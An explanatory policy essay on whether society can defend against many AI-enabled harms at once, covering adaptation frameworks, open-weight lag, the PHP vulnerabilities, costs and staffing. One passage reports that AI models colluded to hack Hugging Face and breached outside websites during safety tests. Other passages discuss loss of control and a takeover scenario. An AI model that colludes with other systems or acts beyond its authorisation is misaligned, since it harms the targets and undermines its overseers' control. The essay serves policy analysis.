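# Can society defend against many AI-enabled harms at once, or must it choose among them?

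## What does it mean to defend against many AI-enabled harms at once?

An AI-enabled harm is damage that AI makes possible, cheaper, faster or more frequent, whether a person intends it or an AI system causes it on its own. Several such harms may become easier to cause within the same few years because they come from the same general-purpose systems. A model that writes working code can help to write malware, and a model that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack with a pathogen. Society may be able to build adequate defences against all these threats, or it may have to leave some uncovered to deal properly with the rest. People who work on AI risk disagree about this, and some think no programme of defence will be enough while AI capabilities keep growing.

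### The harms

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI risks in the second *International AI Safety Report*, with guidance from over 100 experts. Cyberattacks are among the harms with the firmest evidence. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological attacks is thinner. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, but it is hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back. Fraud and manipulation include scams, blackmail, faked intimate images and attempts to change what people believe. Bengio and colleagues found many documented scams but no systematic figures on how common they are.

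AI systems can also do damage that nobody asked for. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, may take steps that its user and developer never authorised, and people may be unable to intervene in time. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Such an incident may involve no attacker, so the threat of punishment, which deters at least some criminals, has no obvious target.

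Other harms build up slowly, without a distinct attack. Power may concentrate among the few firms, governments or people who control the most capable systems. Institutions may also hand decisions to AI one after another because each handover looks efficient. Eventually the work may become too hard for humans to supervise, so that AI auditors have to check AI decisions.

### From an AI system to its damage

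A defence, broadly defined, is any measure that lowers the expected damage from a threat by preventing it, blocking it, or limiting and repairing its effects. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to sort these measures by dividing the path from an AI system to its damage into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and that harm has a wider impact.

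Measures on development and diffusion, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it in stages, change what AI systems can do or who can use them. Adaptation leaves the AI as it is and changes the society around it. It can take the form of avoidance, which makes harmful use harder or more expensive, defence in a narrower sense, which keeps the use from succeeding, or remedy, which limits the damage once the use has succeeded.

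In targeted phishing, a criminal writes a message for one particular employee to get at a company's confidential files. The German Marshall Fund's *When Robots Go Phishing* describes how AI makes such attacks easier and more personal, because it can gather personal information from across the internet. In Bernardi and colleagues' example, the files belong to an arms manufacturer, and the criminal sells them to a foreign state that could copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses.

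Avoidance happens before the criminal sends anything. The company can make the names and contact details of its staff harder to find, and the state can make prosecution likely enough to put people off. (Military strategists call these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment.) Defence applies once the message arrives. Staff training and software that flags suspicious mail lower the chance that anyone falls for it. If only a few employees can open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval, a stolen password is also much less useful. Remedy applies once the thief has the files. The company may have planted misleading documents among the real ones, and the government can make it less attractive for engineers with unwritten know-how to work for the buyer. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter essay on the same framework, uses the example of ordinary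 financial scams, where the remedy is insurance or compensation for the victims.

No single layer has to be perfect. Suppose, with invented figures, that avoidance deters half of the attempts, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedy halves the loss from each attempt that succeeds. The expected damage is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5% of what it would have been. This calculation assumes that attempts which get past one layer are no harder to stop at the next, which often won't be true of determined attackers.

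Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on source-level measures alone. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Restrictions also limit good uses along with bad ones, since a model without virology knowledge can't help virology students. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and adapting to climate change, for example by building flood defences. The OECD estimates that adaptation receives 27% of the money.

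The same scheme gives quite different measures for other harms, as these examples from Bernardi and colleagues show.

| Harm | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation with synthetic media | Criminalise interference; require proof that an account belongs to a human | Verify genuine content; detect AI-generated content; run awareness campaigns | Investigate openly; in extreme cases rerun the election |
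| Terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure | Agree on international prosecution; detect intruders early | Use AI to find and patch flaws; share information on attacks | Install backup power; compensate victims; rehearse restarting the grid |
| Gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers | Restrict automation of high-stakes decisions | Require human approval; audit decisions; protect whistleblowers | Remove harmful AI systems from critical roles; share incident reports |

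Bernardi and colleagues chose these entries to show how the scheme works and make no claim about their merits. Still, most of the entries help only with the harm in their own row. Rehearsing a restart of the power grid, for example, does nothing to help voters who have been misled. Defending against more harms therefore tends to require more separate measures.

### Resilience and the work of keeping up

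Defences go out of date as AI changes, so Bernardi and colleagues treat adaptation as a three-step cycle. A society first identifies, forecasts and assesses the risks. It then looks for possible responses and compares them. Finally, it carries out the chosen responses and measures how well they work, then starts again by assessing the risks that remain.

The assessment depends on early information. Reports of large training runs give an early indication of what is coming, tests before release show what a model can do, and incident reports show where damage has already occurred. DARPA and ARPA-H, two US government research agencies, funded work on hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread. To compare responses, a society has to count their cost and their effect on beneficial uses, and sometimes the right response has not been invented yet, as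 was once true of airbags. Putting the choice into practice can be the slowest part. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were common knowledge. With AI, the pace is faster, the route from cause to damage is often less direct, and some damage may be irreversible if a society acts too late.

Defending against a single threat is fairly ordinary public administration. Handling many at once means running several cycles of this work at the same time, often with the same ministries and budgets and some of the same specialists.

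Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to carry out this cycle. Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience more broadly, as the ability to resist a shock, absorb what can't be resisted, recover afterwards and adapt before the next one. Against a cyberattack, for instance, an organisation can resist by requiring a second proof of identity at login. Dividing its network into sealed sections helps it absorb the damage and keep critical services running, offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom, and incident reports help everyone adapt. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) cites a narrower definition that mentions only coping with external stresses, and says the concept is controversial. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of national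 AI strategy. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-enabled harms, and they took their examples from older threats that did not involve AI.

### What "feasible" can mean

A defence may be feasible in the sense that it is technically possible. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, guesses that cleaner indoor air could reduce the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and he puts the plausible range at 10 to 20. He concludes that no existing airborne disease could then spread, not even measles. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, on the usual estimate, so a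 20-fold reduction would stop it spreading but a 10-fold reduction would not. Even if his conclusion holds, it concerns only what the technology could do, and Buterin grants that many of his countermeasures may be "unrealistic to deploy into the real world on a short timeline".

Whether a defence is affordable depends on who has to pay for it. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive describes American water systems as some of the country's most vulnerable infrastructure, with small budgets, overworked staff and ageing equipment. Backups and separated networks are established techniques, but such a utility may not have the money or staff to set them up. The US government now encourages critical infrastructure operators to prepare for downtime and for working offline.

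A defence that is possible and affordable can still come too late. It must be ready before the end of the adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous AI capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba sees speed as the critical difference between AI and earlier technologies, because societies took millennia to make fire safe and decades to make electricity safe, but have years to do the same with AI.

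A set of defences may fail these tests even if each defence passes all of them on its own, because the defences may need the same people at the same time. For example, an engineer who spends a year securing a hospital network cannot spend that year securing the water supply.

### What "neglect" can mean

Deliberate neglect means choosing to spend little or nothing on a known threat in order to spend more on others. In its simplest form, society accepts the risk and expects to bear the damage. Something similar already happens in software. Buterin expects programs that don't affect security to keep having bugs, because people would rather have more features than fewer bugs.

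Postponement is different because it assumes that society can still deal with the threat later. Policymakers have a legitimate reason to postpone, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. Delay does little harm if the damage grows slowly and can be undone, but if the damage is permanent, postponing amounts to accepting the risk, even if no one intends that.

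A government or foundation may also leave a threat to someone else. That can be a sensible division of labour. OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense*, for example, assigns one set of duties to security companies and their technology partners and another to governments. Zaremba, writing for the OpenAI Foundation, notes that large companies can spend heavily on their own cybersecurity, so the foundation plans to focus on organisations with fewer resources. The danger is that nobody else takes on the threat. Bengio and colleagues point out that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each party has a reason to underinvest. If everyone leaves a threat to others, society neglects it without ever deciding to.

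### The main positions

Buterin makes the most direct case that broad defence is achievable. He is answering *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which, on one branch, a superhuman AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons in 2030. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he reasons, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. He also argues that software makers with good AI would find their own flaws before release, and that people could have a personal AI to check what others tell them. These defences need not fully succeed, since a high chance that an attack would partly fail may be enough to deter it. But he says they depend on no single AI being able to control physical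 security everywhere, disable all the defences by hacking, or dominate what people read and hear. The case belongs to a wider programme called defensive acceleration, which Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, divides into biological, physical, cyber and information defence, plus neurotechnology. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* presents it as an alternative to giving governments control of AI.

The view that society must choose is more often a working assumption than a developed argument, and it is common among security practitioners. Shostack + Friends' *Focus on high priority threats* reports that participants at a National Academies forum on securing AI systems repeatedly called for concentrating on high-priority threats. The blog post accepts that companies are deploying AI fast enough to require quick action, but warns that an early ranking may simply favour the threats that come to mind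 first. Well-funded organisations choose too. Zaremba calls for an ecosystem of resilience, and the OpenAI Foundation expects to put a combined $25 billion into that work and the life sciences in the years ahead. Yet the foundation has begun with only four areas: biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. It intends to add others over time, so it is only postponing work on them. A stricter version of the view holds that some threats should permanently get little or nothing.

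Others hold that neither broad defence nor careful choice will be enough unless someone limits AI capabilities. The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superhuman AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites them for the assumption that loss-of-control incidents are unmanageable, and says this assumption is why so little work exists on managing them. The paper favours resilience, partly because slowing AI down is politically contentious. In the online discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a reader objects that the defensive technologies in the scenario would all come from AI systems allied with one another, and that these systems could fail to produce them or produce poor versions. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that a defensive AI would be at a disadvantage because it would have to obey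 the law and a hostile one would not.

It is possible to support both limits on AI and defence against its harms. Bernardi and colleagues still consider source-level measures crucial, and worry that readers will take their paper as a reason to relax them. Buterin is confident in defence, but he would still like superintelligent AI to arrive in 10 years rather than 3, and would prefer 30. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive way to delay it.

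## Is there enough time, money and skilled labour to defend against all of them?

The kind of delay Buterin hopes for would help because defences take months or years to build. They also require money and people with the right training. A shortage of any of the three is enough to leave a threat uncovered, and money can't always make up for a lack of time or trained people.

### How long a dangerous capability stays scarce

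In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues from the falling cost of matching earlier models. The best model gets more expensive to train every year, but a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that only wants to monitor the most advanced models can track a few very large clusters. To keep a fixed capability away from terrorists, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, it has to monitor more people every year. Toner concludes that doing this permanently would be invasive and would fail anyway. She would rather use the time before the capability spreads, which she calls the adaptation buffer, to prepare for attackers who have it.

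Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, so that the capability spreads later, and by forecasting better, so that defenders start work before any model has the capability. Toner thought the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

The buffer is usually measured by how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, because nobody can withdraw a model once its parameters are public. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that this lag averaged four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and calculated how long ago the best model of any kind had been no better, within statistical error. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model's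 estimated score must exceed that of the older closed model. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Both estimates may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and because closed laboratories do not release all of their best models.

The ability to attack matters more here than general ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short tasks testing one skill each. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched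 a closed model from the previous November. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them.

Later results point to the longer end. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch's cyber index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, performed significantly below the newest closed models in a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It was still the strongest open-weight model at the time, according to The Decoder, and its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks. About half a year seems a reasonable estimate of the lag in cyber. Nobody has published a comparable figure for biology or fraud, and AISI warns against applying its result to other fields.

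The best AI models also improve so much in half a year that defenders who have just prepared for one level of capability already have to prepare for the next. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert, had doubled in length every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two models have since beaten that trend. Even on the old trend, the tasks that the best models can complete become 1.8 times longer in four months and 2.8 times longer in seven.

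The open-weight lag only approximates how much time defenders have to prepare. They have less if attackers steal a closed model or use prompts to get around its safeguards, and more if attackers are slow to use the models they can download. Price is unlikely to deter attackers for long. AISI paid about $85 for one long simulated attack with the closed models in its comparison, and estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models.

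### How long the defences take

The PHP flaws of October 2026 are the best recent case for comparing how fast attackers and defenders can work. PHP is a programming language used on the servers of about 70% of the world's websites. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that in August, during an audit that OpenAI paid for, a researcher at the security firm Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to run code on those servers from outside. Neither of the two flaws required a password to exploit. Engineers had identified some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

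Calif and the PHP developers kept the flaws secret while they worked on a patch due on October 22, but somebody leaked them. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon's finding that an attempt to exploit the flaws reached one of its decoy servers on October 17. The developers released the patch on October 21. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and eventually millions.

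Writing the patch thus took more than two months from the discovery, even with help from some of the best-equipped people in the industry. Some sites installed it within hours, and others never will. Cloudflare had shielded its customers, including those on free plans, about nine hours before the announcement. The first official fixes covered only PHP 8.2 and newer, and more than a third of PHP sites ran older versions. Volunteers or vendors can adapt a patch for some old versions, but Protos cites an estimate that over 800,000 internet hosts run versions too old to get a fix. The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026) adds that some sites might stay vulnerable for days or months.

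The outcome was better than one would expect from those numbers. By October 24 the PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, had seen no successful attack. Many organisations had switched their sites off, including 32 British government services. Switching off is a defence available within minutes, though a hospital or a power station can't use it so freely.

Old equipment takes much longer to replace than old software takes to patch. Energy companies still run control systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet, and some can't accept modern security controls. For comparison, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out a timetable in 2025 for replacing, by 2035, encryption that future quantum computers could break, and restated it in 2026, as techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* notes. The timetable allows ten years to replace one component, even though the replacement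 is already designed. Until operators can replace a vulnerable system, they can isolate it from the rest of the network, which is faster but protects less.

Vaccines fall in between. Scientists published the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely used vaccines that December. Those eleven months were a record, and relied on years of earlier work on related viruses. It took roughly another year to fully vaccinate half the world's population. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut the time from genome sequence to vaccine to 100 days.

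Even 100 days would solve only part of the problem, because a vaccine maker needs to know which pathogen to target. Society may be warned that novices will soon be able to make dangerous viruses without knowing which virus anyone will choose. During the buffer, it can build defences that work against many pathogens, such as the protective equipment, broad-spectrum antivirals and disease monitoring on Toner's list. It can also build the factories in advance to shorten the delay after an outbreak.

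### How far each threat has arrived

Short buffers matter more if the threats are near, and for cyberattacks the laboratory evidence that they are is strong and recent. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI built without planting any route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over its research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

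But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or slip past a capable security team. Many organisations have no such team, so the second caveat offers them little reassurance.

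Real attacks look less dramatic so far. The NCSC's annual review, published in November 2026, covers the year to the end of August. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives its counts, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives the previous year's.

| NCSC count | September 2024 to August 2025 | September 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of attacks | 1,727 | 1,831 |
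| Incidents that needed NCSC support | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6%, while nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, in a year when AI models became much better at hacking. The drop is limited evidence, because a change in how the NCSC classifies incidents could explain it, and the counts cover only one country and stop before the PHP flaw became public. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that better models quickly lead to more serious attacks.

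*AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (techUK, 2026) reports that the NCSC also found that the AI use it observed in real attacks had not enabled any new class of attack. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four familiar routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and flaws in remote services. This supports the view that broad defence is achievable, at least within cybersecurity, because defenders already know measures that would stop most attacks.

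AI has increased the volume of attacks. The security company CrowdStrike says that a China-linked group used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC believes states were behind about 75% of the more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure that it handled in the year to May 2026. States may not have to wait for open-weight models, since they can develop or steal their own, so half a year may overestimate the time available to prepare defences against them.

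The most direct evidence on biological attacks comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely,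 but the range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a small reduction in success to a large increase.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect on completing the full sequence. It also used mid-2025 models, which are now far behind current ones. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, however, argues that language models can now give meaningful guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. Both may be right, because a novice can get good advice and still lack the manual skill to follow it. The trial is evidence that the practical work was still hard in 2025.

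AI systems that act without authorisation have no buffer in Toner's sense. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* reports that OpenAI's models colluded to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that models from Anthropic and Meta breached outside websites during safety tests. These incidents happened while developers were still training or testing the models. Society needs a defence before such a capability spreads, because the first laboratory to have it is already exposed. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument because she thinks people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

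Evidence on fraud and manipulation is still too patchy for a similar judgement. The NCSC's figures include phishing as one of the four routes, but do not separate messages written by AI from the rest.

### Why more staff would not close the gap

An invented example helps to separate two problems that are easy to confuse. Suppose that four new threats appear each year, that each has a four-month buffer, and that each needs its own defence, which takes 24 months to build. Society starts on every defence at once and has unlimited staff. Each threat still goes undefended for 24 − 4 = 20 months after attackers get the capability. The average number exposed at any time is the number that arrive per year multiplied by the years each one stays exposed:

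4 × 20/12 ≈ 6.7

This is a problem of delay, and only changes to the timing help.

| Change to the example | Threats exposed on average |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 |
| Staff doubles, each defence still takes 24 months | 6.7 |
| Buffer doubles to 8 months | 5.3 |
| Defences take 12 months | 2.7 |
| Forecasts let work begin 12 months earlier | 2.7 |

Now suppose that four new threats arrive each year but the staff can finish only two defences. The backlog grows by two a year, so after five years it is ten larger. Hiring does solve this capacity problem, because with enough people to finish four defences a year the backlog stops growing, although the 6.7 exposed threats remain.

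Deliberately neglecting some threats helps defend against the others only if capacity is short. In that case, dropping two of the four threats each year would let the staff keep up with the rest. If the problem is delay, dropping a threat doesn't help with the others, because work on them wasn't short of staff. Society would then do better to prepare ways to limit damage until its permanent defences are finished.

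Unlike in the example, real threats do not arrive at a steady rate, and a half-built defence often gives some protection. The example's largest assumption is that every new threat needs a new defence. The NCSC's finding suggests this is often false in cybersecurity, where AI has mostly sped up old attacks. But it may well hold across domains, where most defences help with only one harm, as in Bernardi and colleagues' examples.

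### What defence would cost

No one has published a price for defending against every AI-enabled harm, so the best available approach is to compare estimates for separate domains, though they measure different things. The World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated in 2022 what the world needs to spend each year to be ready for pandemics of any origin. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in its 2021 *Apollo Program for Biodefense*, priced a ten-year American programme to end the era of pandemic threats. Cybersecurity figures, such as a 2025 forecast by the market research firm Gartner, usually show what organisations spend rather than what they need to spend. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* lists two new British programmes. For AI evaluation, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the extra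 money that Britain promised AISI in October 2026.

| Domain | Amount | Year of estimate | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness | $31.1 billion a year | 2022 | World: estimated need, including existing spending |
| Pandemic preparedness | $10 billion a year for ten years | 2021 | United States: proposed technology programme |
| Cyber defence | $240 billion | 2025, for 2026 | World: forecast spending on security products and services |
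| Cyber defence | £60 million and £70 million | 2026 | UK: first phase of automated national defence, and a centre for finding vulnerabilities |
| AI evaluation | £120 million | 2026 | UK: addition to AISI's funding |

The two worldwide figures add up to about $271 billion a year. The national sums are too small to change the total noticeably, and adding the American biodefence programme would partly count the same work twice. The total is about a quarter of 1% of world GDP, which is around $110 trillion. It is also close to the $252 billion that companies worldwide invested in AI in 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, and AI investment has grown a good deal since. The world could afford to spend this much, and in cybersecurity it mostly does so already.

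Adequate defence would cost more than $271 billion, because that figure leaves out fraud, loss of control and the slow harms. It also rests on the assumption that present cyber spending is enough, which Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, rejects. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," he said. The full cost could be several times larger and still be affordable, but nobody has a good estimate of it.

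### How much it would be worth spending

Even if a society can afford these defences, there is still the question of how much of its income it should give up for them. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) addresses this question for the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts with COVID-19, estimating that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the coming decade is at least that high.

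His other starting point is the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to slightly lower their chance of dying, or from the extra wages they accept to slightly raise it. A common American figure is $10 million. At that rate, someone would pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1% chance of death, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

How much a society should spend on reducing the risk depends on how well the spending works, as well as on how much people value survival. In Jones's model, a society divides its income between consumption and measures that lower the risk. More spending lowers the risk further, but with diminishing returns, and some risk may remain however much the society spends. It should keep spending until the last dollar improves the chance of survival just enough to be worth the consumption given up. Jones finds that, under a wide range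 of assumptions, this means spending 1% of GDP a year or more, even if people place no value on future generations. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, more than the worldwide total above.

A simplified version shows how the result depends on effectiveness. Let *s* be the share of a year's income that society spends, and let the remaining risk be

δ(s) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−αs))

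Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how well the spending works. If survival is worth *v* years of income, the best *s* makes v × δ₀ × φ × α × e^(−αs) equal to 1. If that product is below 1 even when *s* is zero, it is best to spend nothing.

Suppose v = 120, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove half of it. If spending the first 1% of income removes only 1% of the removable risk (α = 1), the product is 0.6 and society should spend nothing. If it removes about 10% (α = 10), the best share is about 18% of income. If it removes 63% (α = 100), the best share falls to about 4%, because by then most of the removable risk has gone. The 18% figure is somewhat too high, because the calculation ignores that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Even after correcting for this, society should spend most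 when spending works moderately well, and nothing when it hardly works.

The weak point of such a calculation is α, which nobody has measured for AI risk and which also depends on the supply of people. If a government doubles the budget for research on AI safety while the number of competent researchers stays the same, much of the extra money goes into higher salaries. Jones gives a strong reason to think that present budgets are too low, but a government can't use his model to work out how much safety its spending will buy. The model also treats AI risk as a single item, and the calculation changes when several threats compete for the same income.

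### Who would do the work

The best-known estimate of a specialist shortage comes from cybersecurity. ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, estimated in 2024 that the world had about 5.5 million cybersecurity workers and needed 4.8 million more. The 4.8 million is based on how many workers employers say they would need to be properly secure, so it is much larger than the number of open jobs. In the same survey, employers blamed their shortages on tight budgets more often than on a lack of qualified candidates. A government could therefore relieve part of the shortage by providing more money.

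By 2026 many large companies had the money, but Axios reported that their security chiefs could not decide how to spend their expanded budgets. This was four months after Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, to help defenders prepare. Some security chiefs were still working out what counted as an AI risk. Most of the people Axios quoted work for security vendors, which have an interest in quick purchases, but their account suggests that companies were shorter of experienced judgement than of money.

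The PHP episode shows a different sort of shortage. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026), the PHP Foundation blamed the stalled repair on its security team's decision process and on a lack of resources. The team had several proposed fixes, all with drawbacks, and no practical way to choose among them. A small group maintained software that most of the web depends on, and for two years nobody gave it the resources to finish the repair. Preventing this kind of shortage costs little if someone notices it in time.

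AI helped to find the flaws, so it may relieve some of the shortage, but it can also add to the work. The Straits Times reports that the number of software vulnerabilities discovered worldwide in 2026 is on course to be about double the record set in 2025. People still have to judge, test and install most of the fixes. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyber responders were strained after a run of serious disclosures in October. He takes this as a sign that the system is working, as more people and resources come in, and expects the rise in vulnerabilities to level off eventually. A levelling off seems plausible for old code, which contains a finite number of flaws, but less so for the new code that companies keep adding.

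Far fewer people work on the safety of AI systems themselves than on cybersecurity. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted roughly 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 of them technical. The count covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses people who do similar work under other names. Even if the true number were five times higher, it would be about a thousandth of the cybersecurity workforce.

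Specialists in different threats are only partly interchangeable. Most virologists can't do cybersecurity work, so neglecting biological threats would free up money for cybersecurity but few useful people. Cyber defence and AI evaluation compete directly for staff, because both need engineers who understand how models break into systems. The case for choosing is therefore stronger among threats that require the same specialists than across all AI-enabled harms.

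### Which resource runs out first

In cybersecurity, which resource runs short first depends on the defender. A large company with modern systems is most likely to run short of experienced staff, though it can hire some from other organisations. A small water utility or hospital runs short of money first, and may then find that nobody suitable wants the job. techUK reports the NCSC's judgement that well-resourced organisations will gain most from AI-enabled defence, while those with old technology and little money fall behind and attract more attacks. Where the equipment itself is obsolete, time limits every defender, because a country can't replace all its industrial controllers in half a year, however much it spends.

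Money is probably the main limit on defending against biological threats at present. Governments can buy masks, monitoring and spare vaccine capacity before an attack for modest sums, and the novice trial suggests that they still had some time to do so in 2025. But they have to decide to spend the money before the danger is obvious. Once an engineered pathogen is spreading, time becomes the main limit, and only earlier spending on factories and research can speed up the response.

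Defence against AI systems that act without authorisation is short of both trained people and time from the start. AISI's extra funding is a small sum for a government, but few people have the skills to use it well, and the incidents start before release. Developers can add time directly by postponing the training and deployment of their next model, which outside defenders cannot do.

The evidence on fraud and manipulation does not support a ranking. Banks and platforms have money and staff, but without systematic figures on the damage, it is hard to tell whether they need more or have too little reason to use what they have.

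## If every defence is worth its cost, should a society buy them all?

Jones's model has a single risk. A society that faces several has to pay for all its defences out of one income, and each defence changes the value of the others. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that such a society may do best not to prevent a catastrophe, even if preventing that catastrophe alone would be worth the cost.

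The benefit of a defence is measured here by society's willingness to pay, which is the largest share of its consumption that it would permanently give up to remove the threat. The cost is the share it would actually have to give up. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends every defence whose benefit exceeds its cost. This rule works for something like a single dam, but it can fail when the defences are large or numerous enough to change how rich the whole society is.

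### Two catastrophes and one income

Martin and Pindyck's simplest example has two periods, today and a later date. Two catastrophes will certainly strike by the later date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption in both periods.

The right choice depends on how much more an extra dollar is worth to people when they are poor. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, written η. The example uses η = 2, so an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a person who consumes half as much. Welfare in each period is then −1 divided by consumption, so a total closer to zero is better.

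| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe and up to 60% to prevent both. If each defence costs 35% of consumption, each looks worthwhile on its own, and buying both is better than buying neither, but buying only one is best.

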